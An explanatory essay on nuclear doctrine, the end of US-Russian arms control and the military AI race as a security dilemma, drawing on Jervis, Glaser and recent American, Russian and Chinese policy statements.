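# Nuclear doctrine, the end of arms control and the military AI race as a security dilemma

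## The argument and the nuclear background it needs

A security dilemma is a situation in which the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe, even if none of them wants to attack. John Herz and Robert Jervis worked out the theory during the Cold War. Some scholars now apply it to the United States, Russia and China, three nuclear powers that are all adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their armed forces. Their argument has four steps:

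1. Nuclear powers hold different ideas of what deterrence is and how it works.
2. The agreements that capped American and Russian arsenals, and gave each side reliable information about the other's, have lapsed.
3. Each power sees the others' military AI as a threat and answers it with its own.
4. So even states that want only safety become less safe, and likelier to misread one another.

In *Waltzing into uncertainty* (January 2026), Luba Zatsepina, a lecturer in international relations at Liverpool John Moores University, argues that Kenneth Waltz's reasoning about nuclear weapons does not apply to AI under present conditions. Waltz held that nuclear weapons make states cautious because any leader can work out how destructive a nuclear war would be. On that view, a few more nuclear powers might even make the world more stable.

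Her reasons concern software that sits between a signal and the leader who has to interpret it. Leaders get less time. They may not be able to see how the software reached its conclusion, and may trust it anyway because they are in a hurry. Its makers will also have built it on their own country's idea of deterrence, which a rival may not share. Her case study is Russia, where the word translated as deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". She worries most about inadvertent escalation, where one side does something on purpose without expecting the other to see it as escalatory. This could happen without a malfunction, because software that works as its designers intended could still misread a rival.

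Russian leaders describe Western military AI as a threat and say that Russia must catch up. In 2021 Vladimir Putin called for AI in the systems that help commanders at every level make decisions. Zatsepina links this to the Soviet ambition to "catch up and overtake" the United States. Each side sees its own programme as defensive and the other's as offensive, so both speed up.

Zatsepina calls her analysis "conceptual in nature" and makes no claim about what AI Russia has fielded in its nuclear system. She draws on doctrine, speeches and other scholars' work to describe how things could go wrong, but does not estimate how likely that is. She gives China only a few sentences. She calls the rivalry with Russia a classic security dilemma, but in the same paragraph she cites the American strategist Matthew Kroenig, who regards Russia as a revisionist power that treats limited first use as a workable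 way to coerce NATO. These views are in tension, because if Kroenig is right, much of the Western alarm is justified.

One of Zatsepina's premises has become stronger since she wrote. When the journal accepted her text in August 2025, Russia had suspended its compliance with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, but the treaty still had some months left. It expired in February 2026, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress.

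### Deterrence, second strike and counterforce

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Nuclear powers mostly do this by threatening retaliation, which is credible only if enough of their weapons would survive an attack. They therefore need a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. In an Atlantic Council issue brief, Kroenig makes the usual case for it, that deterrence should hold if both states understand that they cannot benefit from striking first.

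States sacrifice missile performance to get this capability. James Acton (2013) points out in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that every nuclear-armed state has missile submarines, road-mobile missiles or both, even though mobile missiles are generally less accurate and carry smaller payloads.

Counterforce means targeting the other side's nuclear weapons and command system, as opposed to its cities. Its advocates have an intelligible aim, which is to limit the damage to their own country if war comes anyway. To the state on the receiving end, it looks like preparation for a disarming first strike. Some arithmetic with invented numbers gives a sense of how touchy this is. Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its rival could destroy 90 per cent of them in a surprise attack. Thirty survive. If missile defences then stop half of those, fifteen arrive, which is still a catastrophe for the attacker.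 Now let better tracking raise the share destroyed from 90 to 97 per cent. Nine survive, and four or five arrive. In general, if a state has $N$ warheads, the attack destroys a share $p$ and the defences stop a share $q$, the retaliation comes to

$$N(1-p)(1-q),$$

and when $p$ is already high, a small gain in $p$ removes a large part of what remains.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technological change has made arsenals far harder to secure against attack. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites them alongside Vipin Narang's point that a small nuclear state has reason to use its weapons early and on a large scale, before it loses them. Acton adds that America's potential adversaries also worry about precise conventional missiles, backed by missile defences that could "mop up" whatever survives. He does not say that the worry is technically justified, but it can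 make a crisis more dangerous either way.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side has reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to engage in an arms race (arms race stability). Christopher Ford, in the New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, calls this the most common definition among people who work on nuclear weapons.

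The thinking about crises goes back to Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that fear of an attack can itself produce one. If A thinks B is about to fire, and A's missiles may not survive, A has a reason to fire now. B can work this out, which gives B a reason to fire too. Schelling was writing about existing quarrels and did not suppose that missiles alone would start a war.

Acton argues that the same fear drives arms races, but more slowly. What a state does about its vulnerability depends on how long it has. Within minutes it can launch. Within hours or days it can put its forces on alert, as the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he feared a Soviet attack. Within months it can move weapons it already has. Nikita Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. Over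 years it can build more weapons. A rival may see the build-up as aggression, rightly or wrongly, which creates a security dilemma.

Zatsepina credits Acton with the two-part definition, but he prefers a narrower one. He counts first strikes and build-ups as instability only when they come from fear that the other side will go first. He would not count a state's use of a nuclear weapon to win a war of conquest. This matters for her argument because a security dilemma can explain what frightened states do much better than what greedy states do.

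Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse argued in 1988 that discussions of stability overstate the role of weapons in causing war, and others have repeated the criticism since. Acton agrees that the main causes are political and replies that nobody claimed otherwise. He argues that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better that no leader feels pressure to shoot first. This reply seems sound, though it concedes that unstable arsenals are dangerous mainly when there is also a political conflict.

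American and Soviet leaders used this idea in their negotiations. In a joint statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), they agreed to remove incentives for a first strike, favour weapons that can survive one, and put fewer warheads on each missile. Fewer warheads per missile make a first strike less attractive, because an attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a missile carrying ten comes out well ahead, but not if the missile carries only one. The Russian scholar Alexey Arbatov (2019) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence supports security only together with agreements of this sort, and that without them it feeds an endless arms race.

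### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, links and procedures that carry warnings and orders to and from nuclear forces. The American system has the fullest public record. It consists of some 250 separate systems by one estimate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject. Bruce Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out minute by minute how it would handle a Russian missile attack:

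| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust and sends the data to several warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams must report their confidence that North America is under threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
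| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives a decision to the Pentagon war room, which checks the president's identity by code |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order; missile crews target and unlock their weapons |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
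| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Council first wrote that rule down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Estimates vary of how long the president would have to decide during an attack. Blair estimates about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control gives a figure of under ten. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm the attack and launch the missiles.

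American warning relies on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one should not be mistaken for an attack. In Blair's timeline, however, radar data arrives only after the briefing, while the president is already weighing the options. The timeline also assumes the missiles are launched from Russian territory. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about fifteen minutes, before any order had gone out, and Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles would probably go undetected.

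The United States, at least, does not have to act this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the president is not required to launch on warning, because American forces can withstand an initial attack. Bombers can take off early in a crisis, and submarines would probably survive. A leader who trusts the submarines can wait for better information, so anything that weakened this trust would make the minutes in Blair's timetable matter much more.

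### What military AI covers

The term "military AI" is too broad to be very useful unless one specifies what the software is for. Five functions matter to the argument.

Using AI to find and track targets bears most directly on the nuclear balance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, fears that a rival could use AI to reliably locate mobile launchers and submerged submarines, the weapons that a second strike depends on. He presents this as a scenario and does not claim that anyone can do it yet.

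Warning applies the same skill to detecting an incoming attack. Zatsepina grants that AI could help, since more reliable detection would mean fewer false alarms. But software with flawed training could also produce new ones.

A decision-support system sorts information or proposes options for a human who makes the decision. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, under human authority. Shanahan quotes him but also writes that, as of September 2025, there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Both statements can be true only if the AI remains separate from the nuclear system, and Shanahan doubts that this separation will last. A language model might help an analyst with an assessment that later reaches nuclear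 planners, who may not know that AI was involved.

Cyber operations are attacks on computer networks and the defence against them. They matter because American officials want to link nuclear and conventional command networks more closely, and have said that an attack on the nuclear networks would be highly escalatory. An intruder looking for secrets about conventional forces could end up in a nuclear command network.

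Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a further human order. They can affect nuclear risk without carrying nuclear warheads. An underwater drone that hunts submarines, for example, may not distinguish those with nuclear missiles from those without. In *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes and colleagues call this kind of overlap entanglement. They think the risk in each case depends on the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence.

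The argument holds only if five things are true. The nuclear powers must differ about deterrence in ways that lead them to misread one another. The lapsed agreements must have supplied limits and information that nothing else now supplies. Each side must be building military AI at least partly because the others are. It must be hard for a rival to tell defensive AI from offensive AI. Finally, these states must mostly want to keep what they have. If one of them were set on taking more, arming against it would be a sensible precaution and the dilemma would largely disappear.

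## What a security dilemma is

A security dilemma can lead two states to arm against each other even though both would be content to leave things alone. The political scientist John Herz named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power for protection. This makes the others less secure, they prepare for the worst, and what Herz called the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. He thought that human societies had always faced this problem, and that the atomic stand-off of 1950 was only an extreme case.

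The British historian Herbert Butterfield had a very similar idea at about the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield argued that statesmen had no prospect of overcoming their suspicion of one another.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the dilemma as the problem that much of what a state does to protect itself will "decrease the security of others". People within a country can usually avoid this. A householder, for example, can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. States have fewer such measures. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king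 that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to the Royal Navy. Jervis also asked why, given the dilemma, "are we not all dead?" He answered that it is severe in some conditions and mild in others, and most of his article is about what those conditions are.

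### The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Jervis explains the problem with two simple games. One is the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so they all want the hunt to succeed. But a hunter who doubts the others will still go after the rabbit, and if he voices his doubts, the others have more reason to doubt him.

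In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to take advantage of the other. The two games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes:

| Outcome for a state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | Best | Second |
| It arms and the other does not | Second | Best |
| Both arm | Third | Third |
| It restrains itself and the other arms | Worst | Worst |

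If the Prisoner's Dilemma is played only once, arming is the better choice whatever the other side does, and both sides end up with their third choice. If the players expect to keep playing indefinitely, each may be willing to give up the chance to cheat if the other does too, and the game becomes much more like the Stag Hunt.

Governments do sometimes rank outcomes this way. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but this was still far better than letting Russia build alone, so the memorandum favoured building. It left out the case in which neither side built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

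A state in a Stag Hunt has to ask how likely the other side is to hold back. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4, arming alone 3, mutual arming 2 and restraint alone 1, and let $p$ be the chance that the other side restrains itself. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{restrain: } 4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$$

$$\text{arm: } 3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$$

Restraint is the better choice if $1 + 3p > 2 + p$, so $p$ must be above 50 per cent. Now suppose that a state caught without arms would suffer a disaster, so that restraint alone is worth −7. The payoff from restraint becomes $4p - 7(1-p) = 11p - 7$, which exceeds $2 + p$ only if $p$ is above 90 per cent. The state still ranks the outcomes in the same order, with mutual restraint first, but it will now arm against a neighbour that it thinks is 85 per cent likely to be peaceful.

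More generally, let $L$ be what a state loses by holding back when the other side arms, and $G$ what it gains by holding back when the other side does too, in each case compared with arming. Restraint pays when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

In the second example $L$ is 9 and $G$ is 1. If mutual restraint became worth 12 instead of 4, $G$ would also be 9, and the threshold would return to 50 per cent. Inspections can help by raising $p$ instead. Breaking a large bargain into small steps can also help, because each side can then check the other's conduct before it risks much. But if the neighbour is equally vulnerable, it too needs to be 90 per cent confident, and each side knows that the other is hard to reassure.

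Jervis thinks the cost of being exploited is the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being exploited can wait to see what others do before it responds. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be fairly relaxed about upheavals on the Continent because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and might have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed its intentions, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. Americans later disagreed along similar lines about a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic.

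A state that is safe because it is stronger than everyone else can use that safety to bully others, so its safety does not help them much. Jervis thinks it is best when a state would not suffer greatly if others cheated, but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation broke down.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Two further variables determine how much one state's safety reduces another's. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the weapons of the time. Jervis divides this into two questions.

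Whether an arms race grows depends partly on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. If it must spend fifty cents, the race tends to die down. When the rival spends an extra 100 million dollars, the state needs to spend only 50 million in response, and if the rival treats that as a threat, it needs to spend only 25 million more. If the state must spend a dollar fifty, each response is larger than the last.

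The other question is whether it is better to strike first or to wait with existing forces. This matters most in a crisis. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, the political scientist Van Evera (1998) gives an example in which a surprise attack would turn a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. If conquering territory takes three times the defender's forces, the attacker would still have too few. If one and a half times is enough, the attacker could conquer territory by striking first, so both sides have a strong reason to do so.

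The second variable is offence-defence differentiation, which is whether an observer can tell weapons and postures meant for defence from those meant for attack. If so, a state can protect itself without frightening others. States that want only security can then recognise one another, get some warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. Jervis regards differentiation as the more powerful variable because a clear difference between defensive and offensive forces comes close to abolishing the dilemma, while an advantage for the defence makes it milder.

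Fortifications are the obvious example of a defensive weapon because they cannot move into another country. Russia's choice of a broader railway gauge than its neighbours' was similarly defensive, since it complicated supply for any army that crossed the border, including Russia's own. Mobile weapons are much harder to classify. German tanks led the invasion of France in 1940, but France could have used its own tanks to cut the invaders off if it had held them in reserve. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which look purely defensive. Even fortifications can help an aggressor. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that central European countries would change their foreign policies once Germany had built fortifications in the west and France could no longer march in.

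### Four worlds

Combining the two variables gives four possible situations, which Jervis calls worlds. He matches each with a hypothetical nuclear balance:

| World | Who has the advantage | Can others tell attack from defence? | Result | Nuclear version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offence | No | Doubly dangerous: even states that want only security behave like aggressors | Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's forces, and both know it |
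| 2 | Defence | No | A milder dilemma: states can often find compatible ways to be safe | Both rely on land-based missiles that are hard to destroy, and neither believes in limited nuclear war |
| 3 | Offence | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch each other closely | Both rely on submarines, but each is good at finding the other's |
| 4 | Defence | Yes | Doubly stable | Both rely on submarines that neither can find, and neither takes limited nuclear strikes seriously |

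His main illustration of the first world is Europe in 1914 as its leaders saw it. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most people in government expected the next war to be the same. Governments therefore spent heavily on arms, reacted sharply to each other's increases and sought allies in advance, because they thought a war would be over before they could find any. In the crisis, each army believed that moving first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation and gain a decisive lead, and knew that the other believed this too. The navies, however, prepared to defend themselves, because everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications would defeat an attack on a fleet in port.

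The generals did not realise that trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If they had, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Jervis concludes that Europe could have been in the fourth world if its leaders had understood their weapons.

The example shows that a false belief about the balance can be as dangerous as a true one, but the table simplifies it. Earlier in the same article, Jervis says that nobody could have separated offensive from defensive forces in Europe during most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War. That would put the continent in the second world, which is safer than the first but not doubly stable. He also admits that the theory cannot easily explain why several earlier crises did not lead to war, and he blames much of what happened on Germany's poor choices.

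### How nuclear weapons reverse the labels

Armies defend a country by keeping the enemy out. Jervis took it as generally agreed that no state could keep out nuclear weapons, but he argued that the threat of retaliation has much the same effect as a strong advantage for the defence. In the 1970s the United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Both sides could have a second-strike capability at the same time, and either could protect it for much less than the other would have to spend to overcome it. While this was true, neither had any reason to shoot first.

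When both populations are exposed, the usual labels of offensive and defensive weapons are reversed. A government that destroys the other's cities can expect to lose its own, so it can credibly threaten this only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. It cannot use the threat to take a province. Missiles aimed at cities therefore serve mainly to deter attack, even though they look aggressive. Weapons that would protect the attacker's own population could upset the existing order. If a state can destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground and shoot down the rest, it no longer has to fear retaliation and can make demands. In the formula $N(1-p)(1-q)$ for the warheads that survive to retaliate, accurate missiles raise $p$ and city defences raise $q$.

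This explains some preferences that otherwise look perverse. Some arms controllers of the 1970s opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile fields. Many analysts accepted missiles that scattered several warheads around one target, because these could get through city defences. But they opposed missiles whose warheads could each hit a separate target, because these made it easier to destroy the other side's forces.

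Land-based missiles are ambiguous because the same missile can retaliate against a city or attack another missile in its silo. If one side builds more of them, the other cannot ignore it. Submarine-launched missiles are much less ambiguous. When Jervis wrote, they were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets, and states do not use ballistic missiles to hunt submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it wanted without endangering the other side's submarines. The offensive weapons are those that find and sink submarines, which is why the prospect of AI that could locate submarines matters so much. A government that wanted to prove its good intentions could decline to develop anti-submarine weapons.

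Jervis acknowledges difficulties with this. A state may need to study anti-submarine warfare to find out whether its own submarines are safe. It may also need to protect its shipping from submarines that carry no nuclear weapons. A government that knows it would never exploit an advantage may find it hard to believe that its research frightens anyone.

Others dispute that a second-strike capability is enough. One objection is that if rivals or allies think more warheads mean more resolve, a state that falls behind may lose influence even though its deterrent is safe. The other is that nuclear war could be limited. A state could use a few weapons against military bases and leave its opponent to choose between surrender and mutual destruction. Some American officials in the 1970s wanted options for limited strikes for this reason, a policy associated with the defence secretary James Schlesinger.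 If limited nuclear war is possible, a state needs accurate and flexible weapons to protect itself, and it would need the same weapons to coerce another state.

Jervis replies that both objections depend on what leaders believe, and that the United States could influence those beliefs. If it consistently said that superiority was meaningless and that any nuclear war would get out of control, others would gain little by acting otherwise. This is a reasonable answer, but it assumes that one government has a great deal of influence over what another thinks. Even in 1978 he saw some evidence that the Soviet Union was not satisfied with deterrence and wanted to regain the ability to defend itself. Nuclear weapons reverse the labels in this way only if the states that have them roughly agree that the weapons are for retaliation.

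### Glaser's restatement

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser thought that Jervis was right on the main points but had not fully explained why rational states would get into a spiral. The earlier explanation was that leaders cannot read a rival's motives from its weapons and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser pointed out that this is illogical, because a leader who can learn nothing about a rival's motives from a build-up has no reason to become more suspicious because of it.

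A state may become more suspicious of its rival if it thinks the rival has nothing to fear from it. In 1949 a senator asked the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, whether any nation that was not planning aggression had reason to worry about the NATO treaty. Acheson said no, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. On this view, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence of bad intentions.

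The reasoning can be put in numbers, which are invented here. Suppose state B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that state A is expansionist and would arm in any case. Otherwise A wants only security and would arm only if it were afraid. A then arms. If B is sure that A is afraid, it learns nothing, because both kinds of state would have armed, and its estimate stays at 20 per cent. If B shares Acheson's certainty that a peaceful A would feel safe, its estimate goes to 100 per cent. Suppose instead that B thinks a peaceful A is as likely to feel safe as not. B's estimate then becomes

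$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Earlier work had explored the case of certainty, but Glaser, drawing on a formal model of the spiral, noted that some possibility is enough to produce one. B has reasoned correctly from what it knows, yet if A armed out of fear, B is now more wrong about A. B may arm in response, and A will then reason the same way.

Glaser also separated two motives for expansion. A state may want the territory itself, or it may think that holding the territory will make it safer. He calls the first motive greed, and avoids the word "expansionist" because it covers both. A state that wants only security may normally have Stag Hunt preferences, but if it faces a greedy neighbour, taking some of that neighbour's territory would make it safer, so its preferences become those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of his colleagues in game theory objected that a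 player's payoffs should not depend on who the opponent is.

Randall Schweller, another political scientist, argued in 1996 that there is no security dilemma if a greedy state exists. Glaser disagreed. Their dispute matters in practice because the usual response to a greedy state is to deter it, but Glaser points out in *Fear Factor* (2024) that deterring an insecure state runs into the security dilemma. The theory cannot settle which description fits Russia or China.

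### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics of the theory have long complained that most weapons serve for both attack and defence. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time on this problem and made very little progress on it. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that although the boundary was blurred, practical people could still see that some weapons were clearly on one side or the other. Jervis similarly thinks it is often possible to say whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for defence, even if it can do both.

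Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, answers that the theory depends on whether conquest is easy, not on sorting weapons into offensive and defensive types. Tanks can make conquest easier even if defenders use them too. This is a good defence of the first variable, but it does not address differentiation, which is about whether one government can tell what another's weapons are for.

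Scholars disagree about how to measure the first variable. Van Evera suggests estimating how likely an aggressor is to conquer a state with comparable resources, or how large an advantage it would need for a given chance of success. He counts geography, social structure and alliances as well as technology, and critics reply that a measure this broad makes it almost true by definition that easy conquest leads to war. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, propose the ratio between what an attacker must spend to take territory and what the defender has spent. Critics have said that this mixes up the balance with power and skill.

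Lynn-Jones compares measuring the offense-defense balance to measuring inflation. Price indexes are somewhat arbitrary, but economists use them because they show trends. He imagines a yearly exercise at an army training ground in which one commander gets a fixed budget to defend a position and another gets a growing budget to attack it, until the attacker wins reliably. The amount the attacker needed would be that year's balance. He concedes that this would not reveal what leaders in the past believed. That is a serious limitation, because Van Evera found in his case studies that beliefs about the balance had larger effects than the balance itself.

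Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, argued that the frequency of war over long periods does not follow the predictions of offense-defense theory. He also suggested that easy conquest might make states more careful, since a war could cost them everything. Van Evera found the second argument logically sound but said that history offers very few examples of policymakers who reasoned this way. That is a fair reply to the second argument, but it does not address the first. Lynn-Jones recommends giving up the search for a single balance and treating the competing definitions as separate theories. Later scholars still use the idea. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, ties the prospects of attack to the dominant military technology in its geographical setting, and Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models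 how states' behaviour changes as the balance shifts.

For nuclear forces the question is narrower, because it concerns how many warheads would survive an attack, not whether one army could conquer another. A government still has to guess how accurate its rival's missiles are and how well the rival's tracking and defences work, and the rival has good reasons to keep all of this secret.

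## How American, Russian and Chinese nuclear doctrines differ

A state's nuclear doctrine is its official idea of what its nuclear weapons are for and when it would use them. Outsiders have to infer it from the government's declared policy and from what they can learn about its force posture, meaning which weapons it has, where it keeps them and how quickly it could fire them. They can learn much of its force posture, but they almost never see its war plans, which matter most because officers would follow them.

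A country's declared nuclear policy can differ greatly from its military plans. In 1982 Leonid Brezhnev pledged that the Soviet Union would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Historians who read East German military records after the Cold War found that the Warsaw Pact had continued to rehearse early nuclear strikes in Europe. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

Nuclear posture is harder to fake than stated doctrine, but it doesn't show what a state intends. In May 2026 Russia and Belarus held a joint exercise with non-strategic nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for a regional war. Russia moved warheads into storage in Belarus, and the two presidents personally directed simulated launches, according to *Москва*, on the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg. A state would hold an exercise like this whether it planned to use such weapons early or only wanted others to believe it might.

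American legislators have trouble finding out their own country's nuclear plans. The executive branch must send Congress a summary of any change to the president's guidance on nuclear use 60 days before the change takes effect. According to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*, two Democratic senators were still asking in late November 2026 for a classified briefing on a review that had been running since the spring.

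### Purpose and conditions of use

In outline, the three governments' positions are:

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Deter attacks on itself and its allies | Deter aggression against itself and its allies, and end any war on acceptable terms | Deter others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it |
| First use | Possible in extreme circumstances | Possible after a conventional attack that critically threatens sovereignty or territory | Renounced in all circumstances |
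| Targets | Military forces, including the enemy's nuclear weapons | Unstated | Unstated |
| Launch on warning | Possible, but American forces can survive without it | Among the listed conditions for nuclear use | No stated policy, but growing early-warning and rapid-response capabilities |

Russia set out its current doctrine in November 2024, and the Foreign Ministry published the official English text as *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Russia calls the policy defensive. It reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if anyone uses nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against it or its allies, or if a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity. *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, points out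 that the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state". A country can lose a province and still exist, so on paper Russia has lowered its threshold.

Russia also lists circumstances that would make nuclear use possible. These include a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border, whether or not they carry nuclear warheads, and an attack on installations it would need for a nuclear response. If a non-nuclear state attacks with a nuclear state's support, Russia regards the two as joint attackers. This described Ukraine and its Western suppliers when Putin approved the text.

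These conditions permit nuclear use but do not require it. According to TASS's *NATO, Ukraine creating threats to nuclear security, NPT*, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in November 2026 that Ukraine and NATO had already "formally" created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, but that nothing had yet made one necessary. If the conditions can be met without nuclear use, a foreign planner cannot work out Russia's real threshold from the list. Russia intends this, because one of its stated principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear use.

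The American position is also deliberately vague. In its nuclear posture reviews of 2018 and 2022, the Pentagon kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, but only in extreme circumstances, which could include a non-nuclear strategic attack on the United States, its allies or its partners. The 2018 review's examples of such attacks included those on American nuclear forces and on their command and warning systems. American and Russian doctrine are nearly the same on this point, since both countries warn that a conventional or cyber attack on their nuclear command systems could bring a nuclear response.

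The Pentagon has not written a new Nuclear Posture Review, and instead began a less formal "nuclear strategy review". Elbridge Colby, its under secretary for policy, told senators in March 2026 that the 2018 posture review was sufficient, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, previewed the new review's results in August. They said that declaratory policy would stay the same, but that the review would recommend more options for limited nuclear use. Colby wants options that offer some chance of "favorably managing escalation".

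China's declared policy is much simpler. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, repeats China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". China also pledges not to use or threaten to use them against states that have none. It says that it keeps its arsenal at the minimum its security requires and has never stationed nuclear weapons abroad. Since 1994 it has proposed a mutual no-first-use treaty to the other four recognised nuclear powers, and Russia and China made that pledge to each other the same year.

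Alliances explain much of the difference between American and Chinese policy on first use. The United States has promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If it pledged no first use, it would be telling them that it would let them lose a conventional war rather than use nuclear weapons first. China does not protect other countries with its nuclear weapons, so it gives up less by making the pledge.

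### Targets and launch on warning

Neither Russia nor China announces which targets it would strike. Russia says it must be able to inflict "assured unacceptable damage" under any circumstances, which could mean damage to cities, industry or armed forces. China has historically had a small force suited to retaliating against cities. Its newer missiles are more accurate, and Lodgaard (2024) reports in *Preparations for Nuclear War-Fighting and the Demise of Arms Control* that some American analysts expect China to use one of them, the DF-26, against military targets in a regional war.

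The United States has planned for counterforce for most of the nuclear age. It also requires damage limitation, which means having enough weapons to destroy most of an adversary's nuclear forces before it can fire them. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis and has driven up arsenals for decades. The group campaigns for disarmament, but Jervis makes the same argument, that threatening the other side's deterrent makes everyone less safe. Defenders of counterforce usually reply that it would save lives if war came anyway.

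Colby may want to relax this requirement. NBC News reported in August that the review would put less emphasis on it. Colby also came close to accepting that the United States and China are vulnerable to each other, which American governments have always declined to say. He said neither side can "absolutely dominate" when both have nuclear weapons. If the Pentagon adopted that view in its plans, China would have less reason to fear for its second-strike capability. However, a Republican congressional staffer told NBC that such a review was out of line with Trump's stated aims, and Congress has paid to reopen missile tubes on American submarines.

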